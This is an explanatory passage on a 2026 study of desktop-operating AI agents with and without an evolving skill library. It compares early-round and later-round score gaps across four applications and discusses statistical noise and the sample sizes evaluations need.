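Hu, Liang and Zhu (2026), in *From Interaction Traces to Persistent Skills*, studied agents that operate desktop programs with a mouse and keyboard. In each of four applications, two agents using the same models repeated the same 15 to 26 tasks for 20 to 40 rounds. One agent could build a skill library, while the other had the same interface for opening skills but its library stayed empty.

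The first agent could not use any skills until the sixth round, because the system needed five rounds of evidence before it could create one. During those rounds the two agents were therefore equivalent, and any difference between their scores came from something other than skills. These are the leads of the agent with the evolving library, in percentage points:

| Application | First five rounds, both libraries empty | Later rounds |
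|---|---|---|
| GIMP (image editing) | −4.0 | +5.7 |
| VLC (video player) | +4.7 | +18.6 |
| LibreOffice Writer | +9.1 | +11.8 |
| Thunderbird (email) | −6.7 | +12.4 |

In Writer, the agent was already 9.1 points ahead while its library was empty, so only about 2.7 points of its later lead are new. Subtracting the early difference in the same way raises the gain to 9.7 points in GIMP and 19.1 in Thunderbird, and lowers it to 13.9 in VLC. These corrected figures are rough because the baseline covers only five rounds. Together, they still suggest that the library helped, most clearly in VLC and Thunderbird.

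The tasks never changed, so the gains do not show that the skills would work on new ones. In GIMP, 43 per cent of the skills the agent opened came from a different task, which is evidence that it shared procedures between tasks but not that they helped. The system also repeatedly revised one skill for making a background transparent, but the agent succeeded at that task in only 2 of 35 rounds. Hu and colleagues suspect that the agent could not carry out the steps reliably, which better instructions would not fix.

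The early gap in Writer matters for other claims about skill libraries. Five rounds of 23 tasks give each agent 115 attempts. If each attempt were an independent coin toss, two identical agents would differ by nine percentage points or more about one time in six. Many published gains are smaller than that and come from one run per condition. The main Ratchet experiment had three runs and a control without skills, so it is better protected against chance differences than CASCADE's single demonstration of memory.

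Evaluators can guard against such gaps by first running both agents with empty libraries, as Hu and colleagues did, and by repeating the whole experiment. If an agent solves about half its tasks, they need roughly 1,600 independent attempts per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of five percentage points. Pairing the agents' results on the same tasks reduces this number.
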